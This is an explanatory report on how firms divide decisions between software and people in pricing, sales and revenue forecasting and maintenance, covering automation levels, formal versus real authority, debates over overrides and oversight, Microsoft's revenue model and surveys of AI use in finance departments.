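# Machine-led execution with human oversight in corporate forecasting, equipment maintenance and pricing

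## What the machine does and what people keep

In machine-led execution, software makes a business decision that takes effect, or becomes the default, unless a person steps in. Large companies use it for frequent, data-based work such as forecasting next quarter's sales, identifying pumps that need maintenance, or changing the price of a hotel room. People keep the powers to set the software's goals and limits, approve or overrule its output, audit it and stop it. This report calls these powers human oversight. How much people use them in an ordinary week varies a good deal.

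The arrangement grew out of stock control and airline ticketing. IBM's *IMPACT* (1962), a manual for wholesalers and other distributors, described a computer that forecast each item's sales about once a month, worked out how low stock could fall before reordering, and sent the order quantity to the buyer "for his approval". After the United States deregulated air fares in 1978, American Airlines sold identical coach seats at several prices, and hundreds of analysts had to judge, flight by flight, how many seats to hold back for business travellers who booked late. The historian Guillaume Yon recounts in *Marketplace Engineers at Work* (2024) that they could not keep up, and around 1982 management told the airline's operations researchers to automate the job. *A Brief History of Revenue Management and Pricing*, from INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, traces the method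 to a 1972 rule by Ken Littlewood of the airline BOAC, under which an airline sells one more discounted seat as long as the discount fare exceeds the expected revenue from keeping that seat for a full-fare passenger. With fares of $100 and $300, the airline would sell at the discount while the chance of filling the seat at full fare is below one in three. American's finished system went further than the one in *IMPACT*, accepting or refusing each booking request without an analyst's approval. *Yield Management at American Airlines* (1992), by the system's builders Smith, Leimkuhler and Darrow, reports the company's own estimate of the benefit, $1.4 billion over three years.

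Department stores later used similar mathematics for end-of-season markdowns, and online shops could change prices far more often because they had no shelf labels to replace. Machine learning, in which a program derives its forecasting rules from past data rather than from a programmer, widened the range of decisions that firms could hand over. Amazon called its version "hands off the wheel", and according to TheWrap's *How Amazon Uses AI to Automate Work at Its Corporate Headquarters*, it eventually covered forecasting, pricing, purchasing and inventory planning across the whole retail business. The newest development is the agent, a program built on a language model that takes instructions in ordinary words and carries out tasks with several stages. *Agentic AI Autonomy Assessment* (2026) describes a "progressive transfer of decision authority" to such agents in supply chains, and treats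 how much authority to transfer as a choice the firm makes when designing the system.

### One price, four ways of setting it

Suppose a clothing chain has 400 winter coats left, priced at £120, and six weeks until the spring stock arrives. Any coats left then will go to a clearance dealer for £20 each. Setting next week's price takes six steps: choosing the goal, gathering the data, predicting sales, choosing the price, putting it into effect and checking the result.

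Forecasting sales and choosing a goal are separate steps, and the same forecast can support different prices depending on the goal. Suppose the forecast is 40 coats a week at £120, 65 at £100 and 90 at £80. If the goal is the most revenue next week, £80 is the best of the three prices, bringing in £7,200 against £6,500 at £100. If the goal is the most money from the whole stock by spring, £100 is best, because holding that price for six weeks yields £39,200 with the dealer's payment included, against £32,000 at either of the other two. The economists Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb build their analysis on this separation in *Exploring the Impact of Artificial Intelligence*. They treat prediction, which AI makes cheaper, as one input into a decision and human judgment about what the outcomes are worth as another.

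The table shows who holds each step in four common set-ups.

| Step | Person decides alone | Machine recommends | Machine acts unless overruled | Machine acts within limits, people audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the goal | Person | Person | Person | Person |
| Gather data | Person | Software | Software | Software |
| Predict sales | Person | Software | Software | Software |
| Choose the price | Person | Software proposes; person accepts or changes | Software, unless a person steps in before a deadline | Software, inside fixed limits |
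| Put it into effect | Person | Software, once the person accepts | Software | Software |
| Check the result | Person | Person | Person, helped by software reports | Person, later and often on a sample |

When the pricing manager decides alone, she looks at last week's sales, remembers how coats sold last February and writes down £110. She also knows that a newspaper magazine will feature the coat on Saturday. This is private information, meaning that it is relevant to the decision but missing from the software's data. Because she decides alone, she can use it, but nothing stops her from using a bad hunch in the same way.

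In recommendation mode, her screen shows a recommended price of £100, and nothing happens until she accepts it. She types £120 instead because of the magazine, which is an override. If she is off sick on Monday, the coat stays at its old price.

If the software instead posts £100 on Tuesday morning unless she intervenes by Monday evening, her sick day has the opposite effect and the price drops, even though the forecast and proposed price are the same as before. The magazine feature affects the price only if she reviews the coat in time. The chain can reduce this problem by having the software pass exceptions to her, such as prices that would break a rule or forecasts with too wide a margin of error. The coat would probably not be an exception, because it has a long and steady sales record and the data contain no trace of the magazine feature. Exceptions work well for catching cases with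 unusual data, but private information often concerns cases whose data look normal.

In the last arrangement, the manager does not see the coat's price before customers do. Her department has set guardrails, which are fixed limits on what the software may do, including a ban on cutting any price by more than 15% in a week. The software would cut the price to £100, but the guardrail stops it at £102, and the coat sells out over the weekend. A month later, an analyst reviewing a sample of price changes notices the sell-out and asks the publicity team to enter press coverage into the system, which helps with next year's coats.

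Only the last two set-ups are strictly machine-led execution, since in recommendation mode the software's output has no effect until someone accepts it. Few firms would use one set-up for everything. IBM was already advising distributors to have buyers constantly watch the few items that brought in most of the money, and to put the cheap, slow-selling ones on a simple system that took as little of the buyers' attention as possible. In its example of an imaginary wholesaler with 10,988 items, a tenth of the items accounted for 55% of sales.

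### Levels of automation

Engineers who study how people work with machines have a finer scale for this. The standard reference, *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000), divides a task into four stages (acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out), each of which can be automated to a different degree. For choosing an action, it uses a ten-point scale adapted from earlier work by Sheridan and William Verplank. At level 1 the computer offers no help. At level 4 it suggests one option, at level 5 it carries out that option if the person approves, and at level 6 it gives the person a limited time to veto before it acts. From level 7 upwards it acts first, and the levels differ in how much it then tells the person, until at level 10 it ignores the person altogether.

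Recommendation mode is level 5 on this scale, and "acts unless overruled" is level 6. The difference is that a level 6 system goes ahead if the manager doesn't respond, whereas a level 5 system waits for approval. A firm rarely has a single level of automation, since it can automate its forecasting completely and still have a person set every price.

The scheme's four stages leave out choosing the goal and checking the result, the steps that people in firms most often keep. The scheme also classifies designs, and people do not always behave as a design assumes. Jamieson and Skraaning, who study operators of complex industrial systems, agree with a critic that such models may not describe what operators really do. Parasuraman and colleagues themselves warned that automation "does not merely supplant but changes human activity". For example, a manager who approves 300 proposed prices is doing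 a different job from one who sets 300 prices, even if the final list is the same.

### Formal and real authority

Economists had a vocabulary for that difference before software raised the question. Aghion and Tirole (1997), in *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, distinguish formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Their model has a superior who may overrule and a subordinate who proposes. The superior finds out the facts for herself with probability E, and the more likely she wants that to be, the more effort it costs her. If she succeeds, she picks her own best option, worth B. If she fails, she approves whatever the subordinate proposes, because a blind choice of her own would probably be worse. The subordinate has a proposal with probability e, and on average it is worth a fraction α of B to her, where α measures how far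 their interests agree. Her expected payoff is

E·B + (1 − E)·e·α·B − g(E),

where g(E) is the cost of her effort. She goes on investigating until a little more effort costs as much as it brings in, and what it brings in is proportional to (1 − αe)B.

For the coat, e is 1 in that expression because the software always has a proposal. If the best possible price would earn £7,000 next week and the software's price earns 95% of that on average, full information is worth £350 to the manager. If better software raises the figure to 99%, full information is worth only £70, and she has 299 other products to attend to. A sensible manager checks less as the software improves, so the remaining mistakes get less scrutiny. This can happen without laziness or automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking, which a later section discusses.

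Aghion and Tirole's argument about information applies to software as well as to people. So do the conditions under which they expect superiors to approve proposals without checking them, namely too many decisions per superior and too little time for each. Automated pricing meets both conditions. In their model a boss also has a reason to hold back, because subordinates who expect to be overruled stop looking for good projects, but software doesn't need that encouragement. They also describe "contingent delegation", in which the subordinate acts without prior approval and the superior can stop the project afterwards at a cost. She then steps in only when the loss from leaving it alone exceeds the cost of reversing it, and lets smaller mistakes stand. Auditing automated decisions after the event works in much the same way.

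At Amazon, authority shifted from managers to algorithms while the formal rules stayed largely the same. The Los Angeles Times (2018), citing people familiar with the matter, reported that managers could at first easily override the algorithms under the company's "hands off the wheel" initiative. If a brand told a manager about a coming marketing campaign, she could order more stock than the forecast called for. Later, anyone who overrode the system had to justify it, and the push to automate made managers reluctant to try. They kept the right to overrule the system, but it became harder to use, and overrides were how private information reached the orders. The newspaper's sources also said that the machines had proved their precision, so Amazon may well have gained from the change, though the article gives no figures to confirm this. Amazon says on its website that the purpose was to free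 staff to build new products, not to eliminate jobs.

People can also regain real authority over decisions that a machine makes. *Organizational Structure and Pricing* (Hortaçsu, Natan and colleagues, 2021) uses the internal records and pricing code of a large US airline. One department sets the menu of fares. Another forecasts demand and maintains the algorithm, which decides how many seats to offer at each fare. The algorithm tends to sell seats too cheaply, and the forecasting analysts aren't allowed to change the fares, so they raise prices by giving it forecasts that are on average 15% above the bookings that follow. A count of overrides could miss this completely, because the analysts change only the algorithm's inputs. No single department sees how the whole price is set, and in 11.7% of observations the algorithm was setting aside seats for fares that no longer existed.

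Requiring human approval therefore settles who holds formal authority, but not who holds real authority. *Behavioural feasible set* (2026) argues that an AI system that draws up the options and frames the trade-offs can acquire real authority even where managers keep the final signature. For example, a pricing manager whose screen offers £95, £100 and £105 will seldom consider £120. The argument is theoretical, but it suggests examining which options the system presents and how it frames them. *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), which deals with research teams, gives a usable test. Approval has substance only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks and actually override the system; otherwise the checkpoint "risks becoming ceremonial".

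It is hard to measure from outside how much control people keep. Aghion and Tirole suggest counting how often superiors overrule subordinates, but warn that the count misleads when subordinates hold back proposals they expect to be rejected. With software, the count can mislead for a different reason. If a retailer's managers change only 2% of the proposed prices, the software may be excellent, or the managers may have stopped checking the proposals.

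## Three views on how much people should still decide

The retailer whose managers change only 2% of the proposed prices could stop asking them to review prices, study the changes in case they reflect information only the managers have, or check whether anyone reviewed the other 98%. Each response reflects a broader view of how much people should still decide.

### Let the machine decide

The first argument for automation is the number of decisions. *From Decision Support to Decision Automation* (Bucklin, Lehmann and Little, 1998) gives the example of Ocean Spray, a cranberry company whose managers handled pricing, promotion and advertising for 15,914 items in 429 sales areas. If every item were sold in every area, there would be 6.8 million combinations, and one person spending a minute on each would need more than 50 working years to review them all. Managers cope by looking at regional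 averages or a few big accounts, and so ignore information that a computer could use. Online selling also requires fast decisions, because a website has to respond to each customer within seconds or less.

These three marketing professors also argue that a model will usually decide better than a manager who has the same information, because it can take in more data and treats similar cases alike. They cite research in which a statistical model of a person's own judgments predicted new cases better than the person did, simply because it applied the person's rules consistently. Managers also tend to "over-steer" by reacting to random ups and downs. Bucklin and colleagues expected full automation for existing products in stable markets and very little for new kinds of product in turbulent ones, where past sales are a poor guide. Managers would spend the time they saved on strategy, new products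 and the rules for the automation itself.

Boston Consulting Group (BCG), which sells advice on adopting AI, also matches the amount of automation to the type of decision. *Expanding AI's Impact With Organizational Learning*, a joint report by BCG and MIT Sloan Management Review (Ransbotham, Khodabandeh and colleagues), describes five ways to divide work between people and machines. In BCG's scheme, AI decides and implements when it has all the context and needs to act quickly, as in dynamic pricing. AI decides and people implement when AI has all the context but the work needs a human touch, as in predictive maintenance, which is the servicing of equipment when data suggest that it will soon fail. AI only recommends in sales and operations planning, where departments agree on a demand forecast and a plan to meet it, because AI lacks some of the context. The other two arrangements, for work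 such as product design and planning a network of stores, leave more to people.

BCG's scheme therefore supports letting the machine decide in pricing and maintenance, but not in the planning meetings where many companies settle their forecasts. Even in pricing, the condition that the machine has all the context is hard to meet. The software that priced the winter coat at £100 did not meet it, because nobody had told it about the magazine feature. BCG's evidence is a survey of more than 3,000 managers, in which companies that used all five arrangements effectively were six times as likely to report large financial benefits as companies effective at only one. This is a correlation between managers' own reports, and it supports using a mixture of arrangements more than it supports automation.

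Joannes Vermorel goes further. He is chief executive of Lokad, a Paris company that sells software for automating supply-chain decisions, so he too has a commercial interest. In a 2026 essay for Lokad, he calls for "unattended" decisions, which software makes and executes without waiting for anyone's approval. He had argued against routine changes to forecasts in a 2025 debate hosted by Lokad. His opponent, Jeff Baker, teaches supply-chain management at MIT and runs his own firm in the field. Baker wanted companies to measure forecast value added, which is how much, if at all, a person's change to a system forecast reduces its error. Vermorel thought measuring the changes was a waste of time because companies shouldn't be making them at all.

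One of Vermorel's reasons is that overrides become outdated. Suppose a planner raises a forecast from 100 units to 130 because of a coming promotion, and a week later new data raise the system's forecast to 120. The right figure might now be 130, or 150 if the planner's extra 30 still applies, or 120 if the new data already reflect the promotion. Someone has to work this out for every product at every update. Vermorel also argues that a more accurate forecast often doesn't change the decision. If a supplier sells only in cartons of 100, forecasts of 60 and 90 lead to the same order.

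Vermorel agrees that people in sales and marketing know useful things, but objects to how they pass them on. He wants marketing to tell a forecasting specialist about a promotion and its budget, and the specialist to enter that information into the software. The software can then recalculate whenever anything changes, and the specialist can test straight away whether such information would have improved past forecasts. Under this system the coat manager would report the magazine feature instead of typing £120. Lokad claims that one changed line of code can replace thousands of overrides, with a named specialist responsible for the result. However, a mistake in that line would affect thousands of orders instead of the single order usually affected by a mistaken override.

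Lokad's evidence that algorithms forecast better comes largely from public contests. Doherty (2024), in *A Critical Evaluation of the Assumptions of Forecast Value Added*, cites the M5 competition, whose entrants forecast Walmart's sales from historical data. The 50 best methods all used machine learning, and the winner was a student with little forecasting experience. Doherty, who works for Lokad, takes this as a reason to doubt that the market insights of different departments matter much. Baker drew a more modest lesson from the same contest, noting that 92% of entrants lost to a simple benchmark, an average of past sales that gives recent ones more weight. Neither result shows whether a company's managers know anything useful, because the entrants were outsiders who had only Walmart's records and not the information managers get from, for example, talking to suppliers.

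### Keep managers' discretion

The argument for discretion holds only if three things are true. Managers must have private information, or notice changes in the market before they appear in the data. They must be able to use that knowledge to produce a better number. And they must recognise the cases in which they have information the software lacks, and accept its output in the rest.

Blattberg and Hoch (1990), in *Database Models and Managerial Intuition*, provide the classic evidence for the first two views. They compared simple statistical models, managers and combinations of the two in five business forecasting situations, and the combination did best in all five. On average, it raised R², the share of the variation in outcomes that the forecasts accounted for, by 0.09, or 16%, over the better of the two alone, which implies a rise from roughly 0.56 to 0.65. They also examined the rule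 of thumb "50% model + 50% manager". Bucklin and colleagues, despite their enthusiasm for automation, accept the result for cases in which managers have information that the model lacks. Their explanation is that the model makes up for people's limited capacity to process data, and people pick up on cues missing from the model.

Some basic statistics show why this can work even when the manager is the worse forecaster. Let s be the typical size of the model's errors, k·s the typical size of the manager's, and ρ the correlation between them. If neither forecaster is systematically too high or too low, the average squared error of the 50–50 forecast is

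s²(1 + k² + 2ρk)/4.

The model's own average squared error is s², so the mixture beats the model whenever k² + 2ρk is less than 3. This can happen even when the manager is less accurate than the model, provided their errors differ enough. If the two sets of errors are uncorrelated, the manager's can be up to 1.7 times as large as the model's. With a correlation of 0.5, the limit falls to 1.3.

The same formula is a reason to be cautious about applying a 1990 result today. If a better model halves s and the manager's forecasts stay the same, k doubles, and a 50–50 mixture that used to improve forecasts may make them worse. Averaging the two forecasts also differs from letting the manager override the software. If the software forecasts sales of 40 coats and the manager forecasts 60, averaging gives 50, while an override gives 60. Blattberg and Hoch's result supports using managers' judgment,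 but it doesn't show that managers should be able to override the software.

Later research by Saravanan Kesavan and Tarun Kushwaha on buyers at an American car-parts retailer helps show where private information comes from. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?*, customers get replacement parts from car dealers while a car is under warranty, so the retailer has few sales on which to base a forecast for a new part. The manufacturers that supply the dealers know how the part is selling, and buyers learn this in conversation. In the researchers' field experiment, the buyers' overrides raised profit on new parts but lowered it across the whole range. FM Magazine's *How human intervention can improve predictive analytics' performance* explains more generally that models predict poorly when they have little history or the future is very uncertain,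 and are slow to reflect changing conditions.

Baker holds a version of this view with strict rules for changing forecasts. He would ask sales and marketing for changes only when a product is valuable and hard to forecast, or when a large event is coming. They would have to state their assumptions, and he would check a month later whether the change had helped. He recalled nearly cheering in a meeting when a sales vice-president asked what new information there was, heard that there was none, and let the system's forecast stand. He accepts that companies should automate inputs that repeatedly prove useful, which brings his view fairly close to Vermorel's.

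They still disagree about one-off events and about how to get people to share what they know. A competitor's sudden bankruptcy may have no precedent in the company's data, leaving nothing to test a new rule against. Vermorel says the specialist should write down a simple recipe for turning the news into a number, which colleagues can then examine and improve. Baker replies that a specialist who consults salespeople only now and then will get poor answers. In his experience, salespeople say they are too busy selling, and only a regular meeting gets the information out of them.

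Doherty has a more basic objection, that nobody can show whether an override worked for the reason the manager gave. If coat sales rise after the manager raises the forecast, the cause may have been the weather rather than the magazine. He concludes that companies are only measuring "lucky/unlucky tweaks". This is a good argument against judging a manager on a handful of overrides, but a much weaker one when there are hundreds. If those overrides consistently reduce errors, luck is an unlikely explanation, and the company benefits even if it never confirms the manager's reasons.

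BCG itself leans towards staff discretion when companies negotiate prices with other companies. Konikoff, Stern and colleagues (2026), in *AI Can Transform B2B Pricing, but It Isn't Plug and Play*, recommend that AI propose prices, fixed rules enforce the limits, and pricing staff supervise and override. They want the software to draw on the "tribal" knowledge of experienced staff. They report that profit margins at one distributor rose by two percentage points, mainly because the sales team trusted the recommendations and used them. The consultancy's article promotes AI pricing projects and does not compare the distributor with similar ones.

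### Oversight is often nominal

A third group of researchers doubts that people can do the job that either of the other views gives them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic argument in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), drawing on industrial plants and aircraft cockpits. She observed that designers automate the tasks they know how to automate and leave operators with the rest, which usually means watching the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

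Operators lose the ability to take over because they no longer run the plant themselves. Manual skills fade without practice. Operators learn how a process behaves by controlling it and seeing the results, so classroom teaching is a poor substitute. They also lose track of the plant's current state. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to see how the plant was behaving, but someone who has to take over suddenly has no time for that. Bainbridge reported a concern that the automated systems of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would not have.

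Watching is no easier. Experiments had found that even highly motivated people cannot keep an effective visual watch for more than about half an hour when very little happens. Making operators keep a log doesn't solve the problem, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. An automatic controller can also hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is out of control. Pricing software could similarly hide a collapse in demand for coats by cutting the price a little every week, which would keep sales on target and make the weekly sales report look healthy.

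Bainbridge called it "an impossible task" for people to judge whether a computer's decisions are right when a company installed the computer because it makes those decisions better than they can. People can at most judge whether the results look acceptable overall. She did not conclude that industry should stop automating. She suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short time in each shift, or practise on simulators. She also warned that the most successful automatic systems might need the most spending on training, because operators rarely have to step in.

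Not all of this applies to an office. A pricing manager doesn't need fast reactions, and a bad price is usually easier to correct than the damage from an explosion. The loss of knowledge is a more serious worry. Someone who has set coat prices for ten years has some idea of what £102 will do to sales, while a successor who has only ever approved the software's prices may have none. The successor would have formal authority over the price but not the knowledge to use it well. This is also a problem for the case for full automation, because the people who handle exceptions need the same knowledge and face the hardest decisions.

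Green (2021), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, turned this kind of doubt into a criticism of regulation. He examined 41 laws, guidance papers and other policy documents, of which 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by machine, 14 stress human discretion, and seven call for "meaningful" human involvement. He argues that these policies have two flaws. First, most research suggests that people cannot reliably provide the required oversight, because they accept bad advice, reject good advice and often make matters worse when they override the algorithm. Second, the policies therefore give false reassurance about algorithms that agencies perhaps shouldn't use at all.

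Human oversight requirements also shift blame onto the people overseeing the system. When Detroit police arrested a man because of a faulty facial-recognition match, the police chief and the companies behind the system blamed the investigators. Green thinks the people who chose the system were more responsible. A company could likewise blame a junior analyst for approving a price the analyst had little chance of judging.

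Green writes about governments, where an algorithm may affect whether someone goes to jail, though he says much of his analysis also applies elsewhere. He uses "human oversight" more narrowly than the definition used so far, to mean a person's judgment at the moment an algorithm makes a particular decision. His criticism therefore applies to approving and overruling decisions, not to setting goals or auditing. He accepts that algorithms could make most or all of the decisions where the algorithm is trustworthy and there is little need for discretion, as seems true of many stock orders.

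His remedy is for agencies to justify an algorithm in writing before they adopt it, show evidence that the planned human review works, and get public approval. A company could easily adopt the first two steps, and has a reason to when bad forecasts cost it money. It has less reason when its customers bear the costs, and the public does not get to approve a retailer's pricing software.

### Four questions that divide them

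The three views overlap more than their slogans suggest. Vermorel and Baker both want to use what salespeople know, and Green would let algorithms make some decisions almost alone. The remaining disagreements depend largely on four factual questions. The table shows the kind of finding that would count against each view.

| Question | Against letting the machine decide | Against keeping managers' discretion | Against the claim that oversight is nominal |
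|---|---|---|---|
| How much has passed to machines? | Companies try unattended decisions for routine work and go back to approving each one | Companies run for years with almost no overrides, through changing markets, and do as well as rivals that kept them | People still make many of the decisions themselves and stay in practice |
| Do people's changes help? | Overrides improve results on ordinary products by more than the managers' time costs | Overrides do harm even for new products and unusual events | People who mainly supervise software still make changes that reliably help |
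| Do reviewers catch errors? | Costly errors stay within the limits and trigger no exception, but people who check every case find them | Experienced managers miss most errors even when they have time and good information | Reviewers catch most errors, even after months in which the software worked well |
| Whom does review protect? | Software that meets all of the company's goals and limits still harms customers or competition | Managers with full discretion let the same harms through because they share the company's goals | Company reviewers regularly stop profitable decisions that would hurt outsiders |

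Evidence against one view doesn't automatically support another. If reviewers miss most errors, that weakens the case for managers' discretion, but also the case for automation, which relies on people to handle exceptions and notice when the limits are wrong. Managers might greatly improve forecasts without helping customers who pay too much. How much people should decide may also differ between forecasting, maintenance and pricing, since a company finds out within weeks whether a sales forecast was right but may never learn whether a pump it replaced early would have failed.

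## Forecasting in corporate finance

Finance chiefs use a revenue forecast to decide how much the company can spend next quarter and what to promise its investors. Large companies traditionally built this forecast from the bottom up. Sales managers in each region estimated what they would sell, using existing orders, last year's figures and conversations with customers. Head office converted the regional estimates into one currency, removed sales between the company's own subsidiaries and added up the rest. Senior managers then adjusted the total.

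Suppose three regions submit forecasts of £50 million, £30 million and £20 million. Head office discovers that two of them have counted the same £2 million order and cuts the total to £98 million. The chief financial officer (CFO) remembers that the largest region has missed its last three forecasts and takes off another £3 million. The final £95 million reflects the judgments of dozens of people, and the spreadsheet probably records the reasons for very few of those judgments.

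Cash forecasts need more detail, because a treasurer has to know when money will arrive and in which currency. *Processes and Accuracy of Cash Flow Forecasting* (Glaum, Schmidt and Schnürer, 2018) describes how the German company Bayer forecast its cash flows. Three times a year, local managers forecast the next twelve months of receipts and payments, about 62,000 items each time. Head office specified the inputs and the output, but managers chose their own methods. The researchers, one of whom worked in Bayer's finance department, interviewed 20 of these managers and compared forecasts with the invoices Bayer later booked. Payments to suppliers were harder to forecast than receipts from customers, and forecasts of payments were more accurate where managers checked their inputs thoroughly. The checks may not have caused the greater accuracy, since the careful managers may also have had businesses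 that were easier to forecast.

In a machine-led forecast, software calculates a baseline for each region from past revenue, and that figure goes into the plan unless somebody changes it. If managers produce their own number and only compare it with the model's, the model provides a second opinion. A machine-led forecast has a less direct effect than a machine-led price, because customers pay the price as soon as the software posts it, whereas a forecast matters only through the hiring, borrowing and spending that people base on it.

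### When the forecast is also a target

Many companies judge a manager's performance against her own sales forecast, which gives her a reason to forecast too low. Suppose she thinks her region will sell between £44 million and £56 million, with every figure in that range equally likely. Her honest forecast is £50 million, and she has an even chance of beating it. If she submits £46 million, her chance rises to 83%. Head office may learn to add £4 million to her forecasts, but she can then submit £42 million and still get a target of £46 million. A manager who wants more staff has a reason to forecast too high, because budgets tend to follow expected sales.

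Bayer's managers knew that internal targets and other incentives could bias the inputs to their forecasts. Glaum and colleagues found that forecasts of receipts were more accurate where managers removed this bias.

Software has no bonus that depends on the forecast, which may be a stronger argument for a machine baseline than its statistical skill. Bias can still enter through the data. If the model uses salespeople's own estimates of which deals will close, they can skew those estimates just as they used to skew the forecast. The people who adjust the baseline afterwards also have the same motives as before. The airline analysts, for example, gave their pricing algorithm inflated forecasts because they wanted higher fares.

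The usual remedy is to keep three separate numbers: a forecast of what will probably happen, a target for what the company wants, and a budget for what managers may spend. A company can easily undo this separation by accident. For example, if the board sets each target at 5% above the latest forecast, managers again have a reason to forecast low.

### Microsoft's early revenue model

*Revenue Forecasting for Enterprise Products* (Gajewar and Bansal, 2016) describes a system the two built for their employer, Microsoft. The system is now a historical example, but a useful one, because the paper explains the method and compares its forecasts with those of the company's own experts. Their main difficulty was a shortage of data, since a company has only four quarterly revenue figures a year and markets change before it has collected many.

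The simpler of their two main models applied three standard statistical methods to each region's last 14 quarters of revenue:

- ARIMA predicts the next value from recent values and from the errors in recent predictions.
- Exponential smoothing, or ETS, averages past values and gives the latest ones the most weight.
- STL separates the seasonal pattern from the underlying trend before forecasting.

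The program then checked which forecast, including the average of the three, had the smallest percentage error over the latest four quarters, and used that one for the next quarter.

The second model was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees, each built from a different random sample of the data. Its inputs included the three statistical forecasts, their average, the region's revenue over roughly the past two years, the name of the region and how many quarters ahead the forecast was. The forest could therefore learn, for example, that one method tended to overestimate revenue in a particular region. Gajewar and Bansal trained a single forest on data from all regions for the fiscal years 2009 to 2014, because separate forests for each region gave a less accurate worldwide total.

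Gajewar and Bansal tested both models on fiscal 2015. In forecasts one quarter ahead, the random forest's error on worldwide revenue was 11% lower than the simpler model's. In the largest region, which brought in about 44% of revenue, it was 38% lower. In two other regions, the forest's errors were 1.9 and 2.7 times the simpler model's. Those two regions together brought in less than a tenth of revenue, so their errors had little effect on the worldwide figure, but a manager planning spending in either region would have been better off with the simpler model. Gajewar and Bansal said worldwide accuracy was their first goal and regional accuracy the next step.

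Adding more data did not reliably improve the forecasts. When Gajewar and Bansal added share prices, the error on worldwide revenue rose by 9% for forecasts one quarter ahead and by 142% for forecasts four quarters ahead. Adding gross domestic product reduced the error slightly for the next two quarters and raised it by about half for later quarters. One reason may be that the model needed future values of these indicators, which the researchers also had to forecast.

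In three successive quarters of fiscal 2016, the machine's error in forecasting worldwide revenue from enterprise products was 53%, 10% and 90% lower than the experts'. Microsoft kept the underlying errors confidential, except to say that all of them, the machine's and the experts', were below 5%. For a business with $10 billion in quarterly revenue, a 90% improvement could mean cutting an error from $400 million to $40 million, or from $100 million to $10 million.

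Three quarters is a very short trial. If the experts and the machine were equally good and each quarter were independent, the machine would still have a one-in-eight chance of winning all three. The 2015 test shows how much luck can affect results. The forest's worldwide forecast appeared 77% more accurate four quarters ahead than one quarter ahead, which is implausible as a measure of skill, and the four-quarter figure came from a single quarter.

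Gajewar and Bansal also don't say whether the experts had seen the model's forecast before making their own, or were trying to be as accurate as possible. If the experts had set a cautious number that the sales teams could beat, the model would have been more accurate even if the experts had better information. The result is good evidence that a cheap model could match experienced staff on a worldwide total, but weak evidence about how much better the model was, or why.

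Microsoft's finance department, including its CFO, adopted the forecasts as guidance, and the forecasts soon covered divisions with more than half of the company's revenue. In *Machine Learning Revenue Forecasting*, an undated FP&Trends talk, Microsoft finance chief Wibe Spekking gave accuracy, speed and efficiency as the reasons for using such models.

The savings in labour may be larger than the gains in accuracy. FM magazine's *Using technology to improve forecasting* (2019) describes an unnamed technology multinational where 800 analysts took up to three weeks to produce a quarterly revenue forecast. The company ran a machine-learning system alongside them for seven quarters, and the system needed two people for two days. The magazine, published by an accountants' association, puts the saving at almost 16,000 working days a quarter. That is too high, since 800 analysts working full time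 for three weeks would use only 12,000. The article also reports that accuracy improved "significantly", but then calls the machine's forecast "comparable" to the human one. After the trial, the company gave the machine's figure to its analysts as a benchmark, so people still made the final forecast at that stage.

### How far AI has spread in finance departments

Most of the current figures come from firms that sell advice to finance departments. Protiviti's *2026 Global Finance Trends Survey Report* (2026), KPMG's *AI in Finance 2026* (2026) and Deloitte's *Finance Trends* come from consultancies that also sell help with adopting AI. Gartner (2025) sells research and advice. Deloitte (2025) polled the audience of one of its own webcasts. The surveys covered quite different topics.

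| Survey | Who answered | What the figure measures | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gartner | 183 CFOs and senior finance leaders, May–June 2025 | Any use of AI in the finance function | 59% |
| Protiviti | 902 respondents, mostly finance executives and managers, spring 2026 | Any current use of AI in finance, including generative AI and agents | 77% |
| KPMG | 1,013 senior leaders, March 2026 | Active use of AI in financial planning | 76% |
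| Deloitte (webcast poll) | More than 3,300 finance and accounting professionals, January 2025 | Current use of AI agents in finance and accounting | 13.5% |
| Deloitte (*Finance Trends*) | 1,434 finance leaders at companies with revenue of at least $1 billion, spring 2026 | Comfort with agents going beyond recommendations to make some decisions | 77% |
| Deloitte (*Finance Trends*) | The same 1,434 | Comfort with fully autonomous agents for more critical decisions | 14% |

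The two figures of 77% measure different things. Protiviti's is the share of finance departments that use AI for any purpose, which could include an analyst asking a chatbot to explain a variance. Deloitte's is the share of finance leaders who would be comfortable letting agents make some decisions, whether or not their company already does so. Constellation Research's *CFOs taking on more AI oversight, says Deloitte* reports that 55% in the same Deloitte survey would need some human oversight to feel comfortable deploying agents in finance.

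Forecasting is the most common use of AI among the finance departments in Protiviti's survey. Of those that use AI, 76% use it for forecasting, which is about 59% of all respondents. Only 14% of all respondents use AI under a defined strategy, down from 27% a year earlier. The mix of respondents probably changed between the two years, because other answers also changed a lot. For example, the share of AI users using it for pricing strategy fell from 33% to 15%. The fall in defined strategies therefore might not mean that departments are adopting tools faster than they plan for them.

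KPMG's sample is skewed toward technology and financial companies, which tend to adopt early and make up 58% of it. The growth in use over several years still appears real. In Gartner's repeated survey, 37% of finance functions were using AI in 2023, 58% in 2024 and 59% in 2025.

Survey evidence on whether AI has improved forecasts is mixed. In KPMG's survey, 64% of respondents reported a moderate or significant improvement in forecast accuracy over the past year. Gartner (2026) surveyed 204 finance leaders in the same month and found forecasting among the lowest-rated uses of AI. Both surveys collected opinions and neither measured forecast errors, so they don't establish whether accuracy improved. Finance leaders are more certain that AI saves time. Two-thirds of the AI users in Gartner's survey named efficiency and productivity as a top benefit. In a separate release, Gartner (2026) reported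 that 45% of CFOs said their AI investments leaned towards productivity, while 20% said they leaned towards better decisions. The overall effect seems modest so far. In June 2025 responses reported by Gartner (2026), 84% of finance departments had adopted AI or planned to, while 7% reported a high or very high impact.

These figures show that most large finance departments use AI and that most of their leaders would let it make at least some decisions. None of them measures how often a machine's forecast goes into the company plan unchanged, and there is little data on how much AI already decides.

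### Accountants and agents at work

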